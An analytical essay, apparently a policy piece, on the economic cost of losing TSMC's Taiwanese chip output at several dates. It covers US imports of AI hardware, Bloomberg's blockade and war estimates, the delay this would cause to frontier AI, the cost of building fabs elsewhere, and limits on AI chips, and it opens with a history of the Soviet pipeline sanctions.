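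Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and gas began to flow in 1984. Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machines, had lost Soviet orders for pipe-laying tractors to its Japanese rival Komatsu. Park writes in *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe* that the CIA's warning came true, since the pipeline helped pay for Russia's war in Ukraine 40 years later. Even so, the sanctions weren't useful, because European companies could supply nearly everything the Americans withheld.

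The quarrel did make European governments also consider the political risks of their gas policy, according to an American diplomat interviewed by the oral-history association ADST. Until then, the diplomat recalled, they had left that policy to the gas companies. In 1983 Western countries agreed to avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier and to encourage production closer to home. In 1986 European buyers signed contracts for gas from Norway's huge Troll field, which was still producing when Germany needed more Norwegian gas in 2022.

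## What cutting off TSMC would cost at different dates

A year without TSMC's Taiwanese output would probably have cost the world about 5% of its GDP in 2020, and would cost only slightly more in 2026. Most of the damage would be to the phone, computer and car industries, which already depended on Taiwan in 2020. AI's dependence on Taiwan has grown much faster. TSMC's revenue from AI chips has risen roughly seven- or eightfold since 2023, so a limit on AI chips alone would disrupt far more business now than in 2023.

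### American imports from Taiwan

US imports of Taiwan-made AI chips rose from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $110 billion in the year to November 2025, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Official statistics can't confirm this directly, because customs categories don't separate AI chips cleanly. There is a code for GPUs, but far fewer arrive under it than TSMC makes for Nvidia. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most GPUs probably enter the country inside servers or on circuit boards.

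These economists at the Federal Reserve instead add up imports under three codes, which cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. By that measure, the United States imported about $13 billion of AI hardware from Taiwan in July 2025, an annual rate of $156 billion. The codes include some ordinary computers and miss some AI equipment. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* gives $86 billion for 2025, counting servers alone. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* gives $159 billion, counting all data-centre equipment. Voronoi's $110 billion is within this range.

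The official series for all goods from Taiwan gives another check.

| Period | US imports of all goods from Taiwan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $60.4 billion | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2022 | $91.7 billion | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2024 | $116.2 billion | USTR's *Taiwan* |
| 2025 | $201.4 billion | USTR |
| Year to September 2026 | $282.5 billion | FRED's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Taiwan* (2026) |

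Total US imports from Taiwan grew by about $110 billion between 2022 and 2025, and Voronoi puts the growth in AI chip imports at $103 billion. Both figures can be right only if other imports from Taiwan hardly grew, which is plausible because US imports from all countries show a similar pattern. Horwich (2026) reports in *Much more than microchips* that imports of goods closely related to AI rose 72.6% between 2023 and 2025, while imports of goods with little connection to it rose 2.5%. If AI hardware also accounts for the further $81 billion increase to September 2026, the United States now imports about $190 billion of it from Taiwan each year.

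Direct imports from Taiwan leave out hardware that arrives through other countries. Mexico assembles many of the servers Americans buy, and it imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). China supplied 41% of American data-centre equipment imports in 2020 but 11% in 2025, the Coalition for a Prosperous America reports. Some of the Chinese equipment in 2020 probably contained Taiwanese chips, so the United States already depended on Taiwan more than its direct imports showed.

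Taiwan has come to depend on this trade as well. De Soyres and colleagues put its exports of AI hardware to the United States at about 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

### Why Bloomberg's estimate barely changed

If growing dependence makes a cut-off more expensive, Bloomberg Economics' cost estimates should have risen. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reports the first, from January 2024, and the table compares it with the one from February 2026.

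| Loss of GDP in the first year | January 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War, world | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| War, United States | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| War, China | 16.7% | 11% |
| Blockade, world | 5% | 5.3% |
| Blockade, United States | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Blockade, China | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The war estimate fell because China's projected loss shrank. Bloomberg assumed in 2024 that a war would leave China with no advanced chips, but in 2026 it assumed that China would keep its own chips and face a 30% shortage. China produces about 18% of world GDP, so reducing its loss from 16.7% to 11% lowers the world total by about one percentage point. The total fell by only 0.6 points, so estimated losses in the rest of the world rose slightly.

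Bloomberg changed other assumptions too. It now assumes that a war would cut production of advanced electronics outside China by 75%, compared with 85% in the 2024 version, and that a blockade would cut production in industries that use older chips by 30% instead of 35%. Its trade model now includes estimates of the cargo that each closed port would have handled. In 2024 the economists described the uncertainty as wide, so a difference of half a point between the two versions means little.

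The age of the data is a bigger problem for measuring AI's effect. The 2024 estimate uses industry data from 2018 and the 2026 estimate uses data from 2022, both from before the rush for AI chips. Between those years, the share of world output from industries that use chips directly fell from 5.6% to 5.3%. Comparing the estimates therefore tells us almost nothing about how dependence on AI has changed since ChatGPT, although it does tell us something about how manufacturing changed before then.

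Bloomberg's model also gives AI little weight in financial markets. TSMC's 20 largest customers were worth $7.4 trillion in the 2024 analysis, while the ten largest were worth $14 trillion in 2026. If these values fell by 40%, as in the earlier example, shareholders would spend about $90 billion less a year using the 2024 figure and $170 billion less using the 2026 figure. The extra $80 billion is less than 0.1% of world GDP. The damage would be much worse if the crash caused banks to fail.

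Cancelled investment would probably add to the cost. De Soyres and colleagues expected American data-centre spending to exceed half a trillion dollars in 2025, or about 0.5% of world GDP. Losing all of it would raise Bloomberg's estimate of a blockade's cost from 5.3% of world GDP to at most 5.8%, because the model already includes some of the lost computer production. AI has therefore probably made a cut-off more expensive, but not by much so far. AI hardware made up only about 2% of world trade in goods in 2025, up from 1% in 2018.

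### The same cut-off at four dates

The table assumes that no chips leave Taiwan for a year and that the fabs then restart undamaged. A war that destroyed the fabs would cost more and disrupt supply for longer at any of the four dates.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 | About 2030 (projection from stated plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's AI chip revenue lost | Probably under $4.5 billion | About $4.5 billion | $32–37 billion | $87–133 billion (2029) |
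| Loss of world GDP | About 5% | About 5% | 5.3% to 5.8% | Perhaps 5% to 6% |
| Substitutes for TSMC in Taiwan | Samsung, for a few designs | Samsung, with poor yields on its newest process | One Arizona fab, with most packaging still in Taiwan | Several American and Japanese fabs, with packaging in Arizona |
| Normal yearly growth in compute | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.6-fold | Twofold (assumed) |
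| Delay to frontier AI | 5 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months | 3 to 7 months |
| Main uncertainty | No separate data on AI chips | Whether developers could take chips from other users | How much AI investment would stop | Whether the fabs open on time and how fast AI spreads |

The revenue figures come from what TSMC has told investors. Its revenue from AI chips tripled in 2024 and made up about 15% of the company's total that year, according to Taipei Times (2025). Total revenue grew 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025, and AI chips' share was in the high teens, according to a summary of TSMC's results by the software company VectorShift. Those figures imply AI revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2023, $13.5 billion in 2024 and $21–23 billion in 2025.

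*TSMC Will Struggle to Meet AI Demand for Years, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) reports that TSMC expects its AI revenue to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. If that means 55% to 58%, AI revenue would reach $121–133 billion in 2029. A year earlier, TSMC had forecast growth of 45% a year, which gives the lower figure of $87 billion. It had also expected AI revenue to double in 2025, but revenue grew by about 54% to 72%. The forecast is a weak basis for the 2030 column because it changed this much in a year.

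Buyers would lose hardware worth several times these amounts. American imports of this hardware are about five times TSMC's AI revenue because they include the designers' profits, South Korean memory and the rest of each server.

The GDP row relies on Bloomberg's blockade estimates. The 2024 estimate uses data from 2018, so it fits 2020 at least as well as 2023. The chip shortage that began during the pandemic suggests that the world was already vulnerable in 2020. *Shock-Proofing the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Yusuf, 2022) gives a Deloitte estimate that the shortage caused losses of up to $500 billion, although chipmakers never stopped production on anything like the scale of a TSMC cutoff.

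By 2030, new fabs outside Taiwan will lower the cost of a cut-off, while a second trend will raise it. Bloomberg Economics reports that a cut-off would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, because the United States and Europe will make more advanced chips. The United States could have 20% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, according to Taiwan News, and CSIS thinks it could supply nearly 30% of advanced logic chips by 2032. A forecast cited by the Council on Foreign Relations has the American share for chips of all kinds rising only from about 10% to 14%.

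Wider use of AI will raise the cost. If data-centre spending keeps pace with TSMC's AI revenue, it will reach $2–3 trillion a year by 2029, or around 2% of world GDP. CSIS expects much less, about $2.7 trillion of American investment in total by 2030, or an average of roughly 0.5% of world GDP a year. If new fabs reduce Bloomberg's 5.3% loss by a fifth, to 4.2%, cancelled AI investment of 0.5% to 2% would bring the total back to about 5% to 6%.

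Growing demand for AI chips will probably raise the cost of losing TSMC's fabs in Taiwan more than new fabs elsewhere reduce it. If TSMC made 30% of its AI chips outside Taiwan in 2029, the other 70% would still bring in between $61 billion and $93 billion, roughly two to three times its total AI revenue in 2026.

### How much delay the cut-off would cause

The delay depends partly on how fast compute would otherwise have grown. The growth rate used for 2023 is Epoch AI's, and the one used for 2026 is the past year's. The only figure for 2020 is less reliable and covers just Nvidia's chips. Their total computing power grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*.

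If no new chips arrived for a year, the world would end that year with 43% of the compute it would otherwise have had at the 2020 growth rate, 30% at the 2023 rate and 38% at the 2026 rate. The delay to AI varies less, because better methods would continue to improve AI. The low end of each range in the table assumes that methods keep improving threefold a year. The high end assumes they improve about 1.7-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. When compute grows more slowly, methods account for more of AI's normal progress, so losing new chips delays it less.

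The delay in the 2030 column is 3 to 7 months, with fabs outside Taiwan still supplying a quarter of the expected chips. Without those chips, it would be 5 to 8 months. The delay could be much shorter if AI systems were doing most AI research by then.

The ranges for 2020 and 2023 may be too high for the leading developers, because they used a small part of the world's chips and could have bought more from others. EA Crux Project puts OpenAI's share at about 5% at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 11% of the chips in operation a year later. An early cut-off might therefore have damaged the economy enormously while barely delaying the most advanced AI.

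Cutting off TSMC may be an even worse way to slow AI in 2030 than in 2026. In 2026, a loss of 5.8% of world GDP for a delay of seven and a half months comes to about 0.8% of GDP per month. In 2030, a loss of 5.5% for a delay of five months would come to about 1.1% per month. This supports the claim that slowing a technology gets more expensive with time, but it depends on the uncertain 2030 figures.

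### What it costs to build fabs elsewhere

In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and a tax credit worth 25% of the investment. Yusuf writes that American firms had spent three decades moving production abroad to save money, and that the US share of world chipmaking had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%. He warns that a safer supply chain would raise the cost of each chip, because companies would need extra suppliers and larger inventories.

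Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States vary. CSIS says that, even after subsidies, a fab for older logic chips costs 10% more to build and 35% more to run there than in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said chips from Arizona cost 50% more to produce. Taiwan News, summarising Mickle's New York Times investigation, puts the difference at 25%.

If everything TSMC sold in 2025 had been made in the United States at a 25% premium, its customers would have paid about $30 billion more that year. Losing Taiwan's chips for a year would cost the world at least 3% of GDP, or about $3.3 trillion. Paying that premium would therefore be worthwhile if moving production prevented the whole shortage and the chance of a cut-off was above about 1% a year. At a 50% premium, the chance would have to be above about 2%. Nobody could move that much production quickly, though. CSIS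 expects American chipmakers to need nearly 115,000 new workers by 2030 and thinks about 67,000 of those jobs could go unfilled.

AI companies could afford the premium. TSMC's AI revenue is about a fifth of the value of the imported hardware, so silicon that cost 25% more would raise the price of a server by roughly 5%. But buyers hesitated, and Taiwan News reports that officials thought the new plants wouldn't survive without guaranteed customers, so the Trump administration pressed companies to buy from them and Nvidia agreed.

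This reluctance makes sense for each company even if it is bad for the world. A company that buys from Arizona pays more every year than rivals that stay with Taiwan, until a cut-off happens. If one does happen, a single company's orders won't have prevented the wider economic crisis. With subsidies and guaranteed purchases, the public pays for the protection it receives.

Tariffs could also push buyers towards American fabs, but they would be expensive. In an analysis with funding from a technology trade association, CSIS estimates that a 100% tariff on chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to the cost of building American data centres by 2030. The US government has so far exempted imports for data centres from its chip tariff. A tariff meant to protect the AI industry would slow it if the rate were high enough to move production quickly.

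Governments also have to fund new fabs years before TSMC's supply is at risk. TSMC's Arizona packaging plant is not due until 2029, so a government that wanted a complete American supply of AI chips by 2026 would have had to start well before the CHIPS Act.

### Limiting AI chips instead

A complete worldwide halt on AI chips in 2023 would have cost TSMC about $4.5 billion in revenue. In 2026 it would cost $32–37 billion, and in 2029 perhaps $87–133 billion. The disruption to existing businesses therefore grows much faster than the cost of losing all of Taiwan's chips, which has stayed near 5% of world GDP.

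These figures exaggerate what an early limit saves. A halt that began in 2023 and was still in force in 2026 would also have prevented the 2026 sales. Starting early avoids cancelled contracts, empty data centres and unpaid loans, but not the loss of whatever good the missing chips would have done. If a late limit would cost seven times as much as an early one, the break-even rule favours acting early when there is more than a one-in-seven chance that a limit will prove necessary. The chance has to be higher if much of the cost of a late limit comes from losing benefits that an early limit would also prevent.

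Paying for fabs outside Taiwan helps AI keep growing through a crisis, while limiting AI chips slows it even without one. New fabs could also make a later limit harder to agree on and enforce, because inspectors would have more sites to watch and governments that had promised to buy the output might have to pay for idle fabs.

A government could still combine the two by subsidising wafers for phones, computers and cars while limiting advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which go almost entirely into AI chips. That would protect most of the economy from a cut-off without increasing the supply of AI chips. The United States is doing nearly the opposite, since it has pressed Nvidia to buy AI chips made in Arizona.
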